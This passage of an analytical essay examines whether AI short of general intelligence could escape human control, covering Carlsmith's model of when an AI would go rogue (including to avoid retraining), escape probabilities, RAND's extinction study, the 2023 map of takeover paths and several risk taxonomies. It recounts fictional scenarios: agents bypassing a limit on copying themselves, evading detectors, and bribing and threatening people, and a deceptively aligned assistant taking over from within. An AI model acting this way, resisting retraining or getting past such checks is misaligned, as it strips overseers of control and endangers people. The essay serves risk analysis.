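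The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use much more per task than the chatbots of 2022. If a human-level copy needed a thousand times as much as Karnofsky assumed, there would be hundreds of thousands of copies instead of hundreds of millions, which by his own comparison is roughly the staff of Google. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response by a self-described non-specialist, accepts his conclusion as plausible and treats the huge numbers as inessential to it. They may be inessential if the AIs only need to hold out somewhere, but they matter to Karnofsky's distinctive claim that AIs of ordinary ability could become overwhelming because there are so many of them.

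His argument requires human-level ability, though not superintelligence, and an AI that can do any remote job is AGI under most definitions. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it.

Von Wendt can borrow only the power of copying from him, and even this has a limit. Copies let an AI divide up work, watch many places at once and try the same thing repeatedly. They can't supply an ability that the original lacks completely, so copying a system that can't plan won't produce the ability to plan.

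### General intelligence in all but name?

That limit leads to the most damaging objection to the premise that a subset of skills is enough. A chess opponent has to follow fixed rules, but people trying to regain control of an AI can cut off its power, call in outside experts, change the law or disconnect a whole network. To keep winning, the AI must plan far ahead against opponents who adapt in ways it has never seen, and understand computers, organisations, money and human motives well enough to notice when a plan is failing. An AI that could do all this would arguably be generally intelligent, whatever its scores in geometry or poetry, and von Wendt would then have described AGI under another name.

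People disagree partly because they define "general intelligence" differently. If the term means whatever abilities an AI needs to overpower people, then by definition no AI can overpower them without it, but this definition doesn't help identify dangerous systems. The usual definition requires an AI to match people in most intellectual domains. An AI could be excellent at planning, computer security and persuasion and still be a poor doctor, accountant or physicist. The uneven abilities of current systems suggest that such a combination is possible, although nobody has shown that long-range planning can develop without broad understanding.

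Some ways of escaping need much less planning than others. An AI that spread like an ordinary computer worm and could find new security holes would need skill in only one field and very little foresight. Its opponents would still adapt, but they would have to do so separately, on millions of machines with careless owners.

People might also supply the planning. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, carried out a strategy that came entirely from its human designers. A man-machine system could combine an AI's narrow superiority in some field with the long-range judgment of the people using it. The AI would not have escaped its users, but everyone else may be unable to correct or stop what the users do with it, and it makes little difference to them whether the AI or its users did the planning.

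The objection is therefore strongest when an AI working alone must defeat organised opposition for years, and weak when it only needs to get past a few inattentive people.

### Defenders have AI too

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would question how inattentive an AI's human opponents are likely to be. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control throughout. They distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People became powerful mainly through their tools and institutions, and AI adds to those tools. The relevant contest is therefore between an AI and people who also have AI, rather than between an AI and an unaided human brain.

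Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people have to outwit an AI to control it. Engineers already limit what complicated systems can do by giving each component only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. A bank can prevent an employee from moving a billion dollars alone without knowing everything the employee thinks. They also expect better tools for finding software flaws to favour defenders, who can search their own software and repair it before anyone attacks it.

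They also doubt that AI will be much better than teams of trained people at the skills most useful for taking power, such as forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments could overturn these 2025 predictions, and that would weaken their case for control without defeating it. Even a very persuasive system can't move the money by persuading one person if the transfer needs approval from several.

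Finally, they argue that AIs are given access slowly. Businesses and public bodies usually want to see a system work reliably in minor tasks before they let it make important decisions, and an AI that catastrophically misreads its instructions would probably have failed in smaller ways first. This directly challenges von Wendt's premise about access, because an AI can't use access it hasn't been given.

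The reply is that these safeguards work only where people install and keep them. Most of the reasons Sotala gives for why people might voluntarily release an AI are also reasons to skip the slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it takes only one company under enough pressure to skip it. AI developers are the most likely to do this, since they already use AI to oversee other AI, as the Singapore Consensus noted. An AI in that position has a great deal of access to the systems meant to control it, and the AIs overseeing it may share its weaknesses.

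In a further reply, Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power between AIs owned by different companies and governments would address many horror stories about AI, but says it fails if the AIs cooperate against people. He is right, and AI defences might then fail all at once, but he assumes, rather than shows, that the AIs would cooperate. Defenders could make cooperation harder by using systems built and trained separately.

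Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about what a competent organisation can do. But von Wendt's premise is about the opposition an AI actually meets, and the weakest organisation with a capable agent will put up much less of it. How much that organisation matters depends on whether the AI can then spread from it to better defended places.

### Would a weaker AI try?

Whether an AI could seize power is a separate question from whether it would try. Carlsmith's 2025 essays on solving the alignment problem describe the conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power against its makers' wishes. It must be able to make plans and carry them out, and seizing power must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future for the power to be useful. If a coding task is due in ten minutes, extra computers might help in principle, but there may be no time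 to steal them. Carlsmith thinks existing agents meet many of these conditions.

He finds the AI's incentives harder to judge. He compares the AI's best plan for going rogue with its best alternative, and illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then live on the run under another name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes what she must do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how happy she is in her job.

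These considerations apply with invented numbers to an AI. Say that success is worth 100 points to it, less 20 for actions it is reluctant to take. Failure is worth −30, and continuing its assigned work is worth 10. If its chance of success is p, going rogue is the better choice when

80p − 30(1 − p) > 10

which means that p must be above about 36%. An AI that judges its chances at 26% will carry on with its work.

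Carlsmith observes that the classic argument about AI takeover concerns an AI that can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a superintelligence hardly needs to consider failure, and if it dislikes one method it can choose another. A weaker AI has to weigh the chance of failure and its reluctance to use the methods available. People can also influence its decision by making failure more likely or the alternative to takeover more attractive. They don't have to give the AI perfect values or make resistance impossible.

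But the same calculation can also favour going rogue. Suppose the AI expects its developers to retrain it tomorrow towards a different goal, so that carrying on is worth −10. It should now go rogue if its chance of success is above about 18%, so a 26% chance is enough. Sotala describes a similar pressure between rival AIs. An AI that might win if it prepared for years may act early because a rival could win first. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many prototypes attack despite poor odds because they expect to do even worse by waiting, and some cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. A less capable AI may also misjudge its chances.

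### Six steps and many tries

An escape usually takes several steps, and sceptics often point out how quickly the odds fall when every step must succeed. An AI might have to find a security hole, gain administrator access, copy itself out, obtain money, rent servers and hide from the people searching for it. If it has an 80% chance at each step, given that the earlier ones worked, its chance of completing all six is 0.8^6, or about 26%. At 60% a step, the chance is less than 5%.

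Repeated attempts make escape much more likely. If the AI or its copies can make ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − 0.262)^10, or just under 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. On this assumption, even a rather unreliable AI is almost certain to escape eventually if it can keep trying, and stopping it nine times doesn't make the tenth attempt less likely to succeed.

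The assumption is generous to the AI, however, because people learn from failed escapes. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of alerting someone who puts an end to all further tries. The total chance of success, P, is then the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing, surviving the failure and succeeding later:

P = 0.262 + (0.738 × 0.5 × P)

This gives P of about 42%, even with unlimited tries. P depends heavily on the chance that the AI is stopped after a failure. The AI eventually succeeds about 78% of the time if that chance is 10%, but only about 28% of the time if it is 90%, which is barely more often than with a single try.

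| What happens after a failure | Chance that the AI ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| There is only one try | 26% |
| Nothing changes, and there are ten tries | 95% |
| A 50% chance that all tries end, otherwise no limit | 42% |
| Each failure halves the chance of the next try, with no limit | 44% |

Even one successful defence could protect everyone if its lessons spread. But ending "all further tries" might require a company to report its failure and every other company running a similar model to respond.

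The example also treats the 80% as luck that varies between attempts. It might instead express doubt about whether this kind of AI can perform the step at all. If that is true of all six steps, and the doubts about them are independent, the chance of success stays at 26% even with ten tries, because every copy has the same abilities. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, so neither the low chance from a single attempt nor the near-certainty from many should be trusted alone.

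Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to succeed together. An AI that waited for such a chance would produce few of the failures that defenders learn from. But waiting takes patience and good judgment about when to act, so weaker systems seem more likely to reveal themselves early.

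### Whose control, and how much of it?

The claim that an AI could escape control without general intelligence can mean that people lose control of some system for a while, that a country faces a loss of control serious enough to be a national emergency, or that humanity loses control over its future. The premises support these three claims to very different degrees.

Von Wendt's argument is convincing for the limited claim that an AI without general intelligence could take some control of some system. The AI would only have to outmanoeuvre the people responsible for that system, perhaps for minutes, and good access can replace most of the skill it would otherwise need. None of the objections rules this out, though a sceptic can fairly say that such an event might be no worse than other computer accidents.

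Escaping control on a national scale is harder, because the harm has to continue or spread while organised people try to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards matter most here. An AI starting from one company's servers would have to get through many separate defences, which would probably take considerable planning ability. An AI that already ran a country's electricity grid or payment system would already have the reach it needed. Whether loss of control on this scale requires general intelligence therefore depends largely on what people have connected the AI to, which a government can influence without settling what intelligence is.

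Humanity would lose control over its future only if the AI won almost everywhere and for good. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines the most extreme way this could happen, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three tried to disprove its hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

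They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team took one form of climate change more seriously. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

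Vermeer's team concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult for an AI, but they couldn't rule it out. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep operating without people. The last requirement would be hard to meet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's warning that, once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

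RAND's findings don't directly contradict von Wendt, because the four requirements don't define general intelligence. But an AI that kept power stations and data centres running without human help would need very capable robots and broad practical competence, including the physical skills that von Wendt considered less important for escaping control.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, objected that RAND had set the wrong threshold. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that those who take power by force rarely kill all their subjects. After German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later by any means. One reader complained in the comments that this changed the question, since RAND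 had deliberately limited its study to extinction. RAND did answer the question it asked, but its answer offers little reassurance about losing control, which would have to come first in most of its scenarios. For example, an AI could manufacture megatons of greenhouse gases only if the people responsible for stopping it had already failed.

The same reasoning weakens RAND's claim that the AI would need extinction as its objective. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That is plausible while people can still notice the damage and intervene. If they permanently lose that ability, an AI with some other aim could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, as Bostrom's paperclip maker would.

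But Rotterdam is not a very good model for how an AI would take control. The German army was already fighting on Dutch soil and threatened to bomb Utrecht next. After the surrender it had soldiers and officials to enforce its orders, but still relied on Dutch workers to run the railways and power stations. An AI without capable robots would depend on human workers even more. It would have to keep millions of them working, by persuasion, payment or threats, while some of them looked for ways to get rid of it. Doing that for decades, against opponents who learn, would require something very close to the general intelligence that von Wendt hoped to leave out of the argument.

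## What does the 2023 map of paths to failure show?

Von Wendt and the four other members of his AI Safety Camp team wanted the 2023 map to be a basis for detailed stories about how AI could get out of control, and the project published two such stories that June. They listed many variables that distinguish one scenario from another, then chose two for the map: whether an AI acts alone or together with people, and whether one system dominates or several compete. They meant the map to follow each route only until the AI becomes uncontrollable, so they didn't have to explain how it would hold on to power for decades. In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues call the map preliminary and very likely incomplete, and ask readers to suggest routes they missed.

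### Four assumptions and a stopping point

The map rests on four stated assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced AI will probably be uncontrollable.
2. It doesn't have to be an AGI or a superintelligence. It only needs the abilities to overcome human intervention, such as hacking, manipulating people and preventing them from coordinating.
3. People will be able to build an uncontrollable AI before they know how to give it a provably beneficial goal, so it will be misaligned by default.
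4. There is a significant probability that such an AI would cause an existential catastrophe.

Here, an AI counts as "uncontrollable" only if it can defeat all human interventions. This is slightly stricter than von Wendt's own definition, which requires it to be able to defeat only nearly all of them.

The assumption about misalignment treats a goal that nobody can prove is good as if it were bad. Employers can't prove that a new accountant is honest either, but most accountants are. The team then argues that misalignment would lead to catastrophe because far more states of the world would destroy what people value than preserve it. Counting those states doesn't show how likely bad goals are, because developers don't pick an AI's goal at random from all possible states of the world. They train it on human writing and reward behaviour people like, which presumably makes some goals much more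 likely than others.

O'Connell and colleagues chose uncontrollability as the map's endpoint because what an AI does afterwards depends on its goal. This also means they don't have to distinguish futures in which everyone dies from futures full of suffering, since people should avoid both. But parts of the map continue past that point, to wars between AIs and to a single AI that rules the world.

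### Who acts, and how many

An autonomous AI acts independently of people. In a man-machine system, one or more humans consistently work with one or more AIs towards a goal, as in a corporation that maximises shareholder value or a state that seeks global power. The people can supply the goal, the model of the world and the strategic awareness, while the AI, which could be a chatbot that never acts by itself, supplies superhuman skill at something like hacking or military strategy.

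In a unipolar scenario, one AI or man-machine system improves itself until it is so far ahead of its rivals that it effectively rules the world. Multipolar scenarios have several such systems. Each might be harmless alone, but together they could form something that nobody controls.

One program can run as thousands of copies, so O'Connell and colleagues count AIs by their goals. AIs that optimise for the same utility function, which scores every outcome by how desirable it is, count as one AI. For example, ten thousand copies that all work to maximise one company's profits are a single AI. Two identical programs count as separate AIs if they have rival goals.

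The rule is hard to apply to current systems. *AI Agents Have Contextual Utility Functions*, a forum post, disputes the common assumption that an AI tries to maximise one constant utility function. The same language model may help both the prosecutor and the defence, and it isn't obvious whether that makes it one AI or two.

The two distinctions produce four combinations:

| | Several systems | One dominant system |
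|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI | Many AIs take over more and more control, and society may break down | A misaligned AI dominates the future and probably destroys humanity |
| Man-machine systems | The situation in 2023 | A company or state controls the world and imposes its values |

The team saw no immediate existential risk in 2023. The breakdown comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes a slow catastrophe caused by machines good at delivering whatever people can measure. Rule by one company or state would not necessarily end humanity, but it could make the rulers' values permanent, which the team compared to Orwell's *1984*.

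### The branches

A second, more detailed map leaves out the number of systems and shows the routes as branching sequences of steps. O'Connell and colleagues expect several of these routes to unfold at once until one causes a catastrophe.

In the upper half of this map, people are still more or less in control. They automate technical progress, understand their technology less and less, and come to depend on it. Meanwhile, the systems pursue measurable targets that increasingly differ from what people wanted, and eventually society breaks down.

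Alternatively, one man-machine system gains a decisive advantage and comes to dominate the world. Its leaders might then lock in their values, but the team thinks a "takeover from within" is more likely. As the AI improves, the leaders rely more on its decisions, either willingly or because it manipulates them. Eventually the AI makes the decisions and the leaders are figureheads, so the man-machine system has become an autonomous AI. Sotala's AI adviser, whose advice no manager dares to ignore, is at an early stage of this process.

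One reader thought the takeover scenario required very few assumptions, because it would probably be easy to train a model to predict what the humans in the system do. Such a model would make a finance director easier to replace, but she would still have the legal authority to sign, and someone would have to decide to stop asking for her signature. A takeover from within consists largely of such decisions, so people would have many chances to stop it, although each decision may look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

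The lower half of the map begins with a docile AI, such as an advanced language model. Developers turn it into an agent, as open-source projects like AutoGPT were trying to do in 2023, and increase its general intelligence. It eventually develops strategic awareness, and then instrumental goals such as gaining power and improving itself. If other AIs are similarly capable, the AIs may go to war with each other, which could destroy the infrastructure that supply chains rely on and cause civilisation to collapse. An AI that wins this war, or starts far enough ahead, becomes a superintelligent singleton, a single agent that dominates the future.

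The remaining branch is accident, which can happen even if the AI is neither misaligned nor uncontrollable. An AI-run hacking attack might destroy most networked infrastructure, or a clumsy attempt at mass manipulation might start a nuclear war. The team concedes that this branch isn't specifically relevant to preventing uncontrollable AI.

### The singleton attractor hypothesis

An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. O'Connell and colleagues believe that a dominant misaligned AI is an attractor and that the other three combinations are unstable. Their singleton attractor hypothesis is that all AI systems will eventually converge on a single utility function, no matter how many systems there are at the start or how people and AIs share power.

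Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in a 2005 article. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), he left open whether the world would end up with one but said he believed it would. His use of the term is broader than the team's. As *Utopia in the Fog* explains, it also covers a global governing body, or even a moral code with the right properties. Governments could therefore create a singleton by agreement. The map does not include this more hopeful version, though the team would presumably expect the governing body's AI advisers to take over from within.

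Their main argument concerns competition. If several organisations build comparably powerful AIs at about the same time, and each AI can improve itself, power will probably shift rapidly to the one that improves fastest. Humans in conflict often do better by cooperating, because nobody can increase their own mental capacity much and other people have skills they lack. An AI with effectively unbounded intelligence could acquire any skill, so O'Connell and colleagues conclude that it would gain nothing from cooperating with less intelligent AIs that have other goals. If people dominate instead, takeover from within leads to the same result.

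The team's other evidence is that early humans exterminated all other human species and many other mammals. This supports the idea that a more intelligent group can displace a less intelligent one, but not that everyone ends up with the same goal. Humanity rules the planet, but its billions of members want different things, so humanity is multipolar by the map's counting rule.

These arguments are about one AI defeating the rest, but AIs could also converge on one utility function by making a bargain. In the team's example, an AI that wants paperclips merges with one that loves cats, and together they make cat-like paperclips. O'Connell and colleagues think domination is more likely, because a bargain holds only while the parties' relative strengths stay roughly constant. They treat merging as an objection to their view, but it would confirm the hypothesis as they worded it, because the merged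 AIs would share a utility function and count as one. A merger might also be much less dangerous than conquest, especially if people took part in the bargain.

### Can rivals hold a balance?

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, made this question precise enough to calculate. They imagine two AGIs that both seek power. The first plans an attack that will permanently disempower the second unless the second has prepared a defence. Preparing and carrying out the attack takes a time AT, the defence takes DT, and the second AI's development lags behind the first's by LT. The attack succeeds, leaving one dominant AI, if

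AT < LT + DT

The time an AI needs to become capable of attack or defence doesn't matter if it is the same for both, because it delays them equally.

In one example, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3 (the choice of days is only for illustration). The defender is ready after 18 days on average, 12 days before the attack. With the assumed uncertainty, the chance that one AI ends up dominant is only about 0.3%. If the defence took 15 days instead of 3, both sides would be ready at the same time on average and the chance would be 50%. In another example, the lag is 60 days, the attack takes 6 and the defence 3, and domination is almost certain.

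Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards values that favour the attacker. Suppose a network has 100 equally well hidden flaws, and the attacker and defender find one each. There is a 99% chance that the defender has repaired the wrong one. But if the defender finds 95 flaws, the attacker's single flaw has only a 5% chance of being among those that remain. Heavy investment can therefore favour defence. More groups working on AGI also help, by shortening the lag between them.

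The model shows how one AI could come to dominate, but the result depends on the starting conditions, so the model doesn't support the claim that this happens regardless of them. O'Connell and colleagues could fairly answer that a defence that holds today may fail after the attacker has improved for another year. Comparing one attack with one defence can't settle whether it will.

If a balance is possible, it may also be desirable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If a single AGI rules, it has a 90% chance of being misaligned. If there are a hundred, about ten should be aligned, and people might join coalitions with others, as small states do. They tentatively prefer this outcome, but acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. Their argument also depends on the AIs' chances of alignment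 being fairly independent. If every company used the same flawed training method, all hundred might be misaligned.

### What could a weaker AI offer?

A more intelligent AI can still gain from trading with a less intelligent one, as long as computing power is limited. The reasoning is the same as in David Ricardo's 1817 argument that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

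Suppose the stronger AI can design ten chips or check ten programs in an hour, while the weaker AI can design one chip or check four programs. If the weaker AI checks four programs for the stronger one, the stronger AI saves enough time to design four chips. It can give two of these to the weaker AI and keep two. The weaker AI also gains, because it could have designed only one chip in that hour.

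Trade is better than working alone here, but it may not be better than robbery. If the stronger AI seized its partner's computers and ran them as productively as its own, it would get ten chips an hour from them instead of two. Its choice depends on how much damage the seizure would cause, how likely it is to fail and what retaliation would follow. Weaker AIs can make seizure less attractive by defending themselves and forming alliances. The team's conclusion may therefore be right where conquest carries little risk or loss, but superior intelligence alone doesn't guarantee those conditions.

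*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, another forum post, claims that complex adaptive systems tend to settle into cooperation and that defection is the pathological exception. The claim is as sweeping as the hypothesis it contradicts, and either could be wrong, depending on how many resources conquest uses up.

### Does the leader keep pulling away?

Even a small difference in speed can produce a large gap if it lasts. If two AIs start out equally capable and one improves by 12% a month and the other by 10%, the faster one is about 2.9 times as capable after five years. But if the slower developer can copy everything the leader does with a six-month delay, through published research, departing staff or theft, the leader's advantage never exceeds 1.12^6, or about twofold. Copying offers less protection if improvement accelerates, as the team expects when AIs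 improve themselves, because the same delay then leaves a growing gap.

A dominant AI also has to remain a single AI. Palladium argues that no agent could define the entire future, or even stay coherent within a limited sphere of influence, and cites the struggles of the best alignment researchers as evidence. This complicates the map, because if people can't reliably give an AI the goal they want, an AI that builds its own successor might have the same difficulty.

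A reader of one of the team's stories gave a hypothetical example as a reason for optimism about human efforts at alignment. Each round of improvement makes an AI 50% more capable and changes its values by 0.1%. After 32 rounds, it is about 430,000 times as capable, and its values have drifted by only about 3%. If it instead lost 5% of its original values in each round, only about 19% would remain. A superintelligence might know how to prevent such drift, but the AI would need the solution early, when it was little better at alignment research than the people who had failed to find one.

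### No AGI at the start, superintelligence at the end

The map is based on the assumption that an AI can become uncontrollable without being an AGI. But on the agent branch, the AI develops strategic awareness only after its general intelligence has increased, and the branch ends with a superintelligent singleton. The argument against cooperation also requires intelligence with effectively no upper limit. O'Connell and colleagues conclude with a warning about crossing "a certain threshold of intelligence", although von Wendt had proposed the term "uncontrollable AI" partly to stop people from waiting for such thresholds.

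These claims are compatible if, as von Wendt expected, an AI escapes correction first and becomes superintelligent later. But the evidence that an AI could escape correction doesn't support the claim that it would then become superintelligent. Growing dependence, an accidental cyberattack or a war between moderately capable agents could devastate a society without any superintelligence.

Without the attractor, though, such a disaster might not be permanent. People could shut down the surviving agents, rebuild and learn from what happened. The team concludes that humanity's only hope may be to leave certain technologies undeveloped until someone proves beyond reasonable doubt that they can give an uncontrollable AI a beneficial goal. The case for such a strict rule is much stronger if every route leads to the same irreversible end than if people can recover from most of them.

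### Two failure stories

*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed story for the branch where a tool becomes an agent and AIs then fight each other. In the story, open-source developers build an agent that can rewrite the scripts it uses to send requests to language models, so it gets better at using those models without changing them. Its goal is to raise its average score on tests such as chess and mathematics.

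The developers add a routine to stop the agent from running more than one copy of itself, which produces an error whenever the agent tries to copy itself. The agent treats the error as a bug and gets around it with help from another model. A developer turns off the server the next day, but test results keep arriving from copies elsewhere.

People write programs to detect the copies. These remove the copies that are easy to find, while the best hidden ones survive and multiply, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. When companies shut off access to large language models, some agents copy smaller models to other servers. Others bribe and threaten people. The agents also fight one another for computing power, and the side effects include blackouts and empty supermarkets. None of the agents in the story is "a true AGI" at this point. The blackouts also hurt the strongest agent, so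 it offers to restore order if people follow its instructions. Most people are grateful, and it ends up controlling most technical infrastructure.

This ending doesn't fit the hypothesis very well, because weaker parties evidently still have something to trade, at least for a while. The winning agent cooperates with less intelligent humans because they can restore the servers and electricity it needs.

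In its summary of the project, AI Safety Camp (2023) says the story shows that even an open-source project short of AGI could become uncontrollable "under certain conditions". Von Wendt and colleagues state these conditions. Open-source agents have to succeed, and self-improvement by rewriting scripts has to go much further than anyone had shown. No leading company can have built an AGI first, because a sufficiently powerful one would probably stop the agents as a threat to its own plans. This route is therefore open only for a limited period. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, commented that open-source models weren't smart enough to start such a process and that the best systems would always be in the big laboratories. Von Wendt agreed that the scenario wasn't the most likely one, and said the team had chosen it because few people had described it in detail.

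The second story, *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the branch in which a man-machine system becomes dominant and its AI takes over from within. A company called MegaAI builds an assistant, Friendlyface, that beats the average human on every standard test of intelligence and beats experts on most. Friendlyface is therefore roughly an AGI from the start, so the story can't support the claim that AI could become uncontrollable without AGI.

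The company's safety team worries about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Managers give the team four weeks to prove that Friendlyface is deceptive, and release it when the team can't. The map recommends the opposite burden of proof. Friendlyface becomes hugely popular, and the finance chief admits that each morning she reads the emails it wrote for her and says "send", sometimes without knowing the recipient. A year after the launch, the board members mostly obey their assistants. MegaAI keeps building data centres and automated factories that its managers can't explain.

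Deception may be less important to this takeover than the paper suggests. The managers stop making decisions because Friendlyface's advice works, and an honest assistant with equally good advice could have made them just as dependent. Friendlyface's hidden goal matters later, when people try to resist and it has them dismissed, jailed or killed.

One reader thought such a takeover through persuasion was much more likely than most people believe, but wanted an account of hacking and of the AI speeding up its own research. Another complained that the story never reveals the AI's goal, so readers can't tell whether the outcome is bad. A co-author replied that a superintelligence with almost any goal would turn Earth into computing machinery to become more intelligent, killing everyone as a side effect. A sceptic answered that Earth holds only a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources and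 is too warm to be a good place for computers, so the AI could easily leave it alone. Even a commenter who disputed extinction accepted that most goals a superintelligence might have would leave people without power.

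## How else have researchers sorted the routes?

The 2023 map sorts routes by whether an AI acts alone or with people and by how many systems dominate. Those distinctions suit someone writing a story about how people lose control, but a lawyer deciding whom to hold liable or a laboratory deciding which experiments to fund needs different ones. Researchers have proposed at least seven other schemes since 2015. Most address different questions, so they are not rival theories of the same danger, and they vary widely in how much they cover AI short of AGI.

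### Who or what made the AI dangerous?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), tried to explain how a dangerous AI gets that way. He sorts cases by when the danger arose, before or after deployment, and by its cause. People may cause it on purpose or by mistake, it may come from the AI's surroundings, or the AI may bring it about independently by modifying itself. His examples range from the ordinary to the very strange:

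| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A saboteur with access to the project alters the code | Hackers reverse a medical AI's goal, so that it tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | The designers give the AI a goal that conflicts with human values | The AI mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | People run a program they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the AI friendly |
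| Independently | An AI improves itself and begins to pursue its own goals | A self-improved AI pretends to be harmless for years, then takes over |

Yampolskiy thinks a robot that becomes self-aware and rebels is probably the least likely path. He worries most about AI that someone deliberately makes malevolent, because that person can also build in every other kind of flaw. Most of the routes in his table don't require general intelligence, and he discusses viruses, military drones and programs that only answer questions. The exception is the bottom row, where he has self-improving systems in mind.

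*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database with its own classification of AI risks, later used this scheme as the starting point for sorting their causes, partly because it was simple and widely cited.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, found a gap in it, which is that Yampolskiy assumes an AI's creators share an intention. If several companies build systems with different aims and the harm arises between them, nobody intended the combination. Nobody made a mistake in designing it either, since nobody designed it. Critch and Russell therefore sort large-scale harms by who is accountable. To classify a harm, one answers these questions in order and stops at the first "no":

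1. Did a unified group create the AI? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, the type is wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, the type is criminal weaponisation, and if they were, it is state weaponisation.

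Critch and Russell designed their taxonomy so that every large-scale harm from AI fits into some category, an idea they took from the fault trees that safety engineers draw. They admit that covering every case is of little use on its own, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would do that too. A taxonomy is useful only if it reveals risks that people had missed or suggests what to do about them.

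The flash crash of 2010 shows how diffusion of responsibility can cause harm even when the programs involved are nowhere near general intelligence. Stock-trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. None of the five questions is about an AI's ability. The Playbook's scenario of an automated production network matches a story Critch and Russell tell under diffusion of responsibility.

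The same breadth brings in harms that have little to do with losing control. In one of TASRA's examples of an unexpectedly big impact, a social media company generates hate speech to test its filters and accidentally leaks it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers ways everyone might die, notes that TASRA has no variable for whether people help cause a catastrophe, or how many do.

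### Levels of ability or conditions for danger

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) aims to list AI catastrophes as fully as possible, including ones that had gone out of fashion. It sorts them by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is acting. Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI to become steadily more powerful, so the level at which a catastrophe becomes possible indicates how long people have to prepare for it. Prevention also depends on who or what is acting, because a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company owner who gambles with safety and an AI with its own goals all call for different measures.

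Their lowest level is narrow AI. The next is young AI, which is more capable than most people but not superintelligent, and may still have to fight for its survival. Mature AI is AI that has already taken over the Earth.

Turchin and Denkenberger put narrow AI in a separate class because they think methods for controlling a superintelligence probably wouldn't apply to it. Narrow AI depends mainly on people, and that dependence can itself be dangerous. They imagine ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, that keeps the money in cryptocurrency and pays people to install it on other computers and add new abilities. The program would keep getting better even though it couldn't improve itself. In another scenario, a nuclear power's secret service uses narrow AI to get more out of its existing weapons, money and information, and gains a decisive advantage over everyone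 else.

The boundary between narrow and young AI no longer works well. Current language models are hardly narrow, but they are not clearly more capable than most people either, because their abilities are too uneven to place on a single scale of power.

A scheme can avoid this problem by leaving out levels of intelligence. Whittlestone and Hobbs published one in 2026 at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Gruetzemacher (2026) reports in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that they treat misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment as conditions for loss of control. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, so the dangerous condition is presumably a lack of corrigibility. Empowerment presumably means an AI's access and resources.

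Conditions differ from categories because a single case can meet several at once, and each suggests its own safeguard. A company could train the AI better, make it easier to correct or give it less access. This approach is close to von Wendt's, since he also argued that access could make up for a lack of skill.

### Comparing stories of takeover

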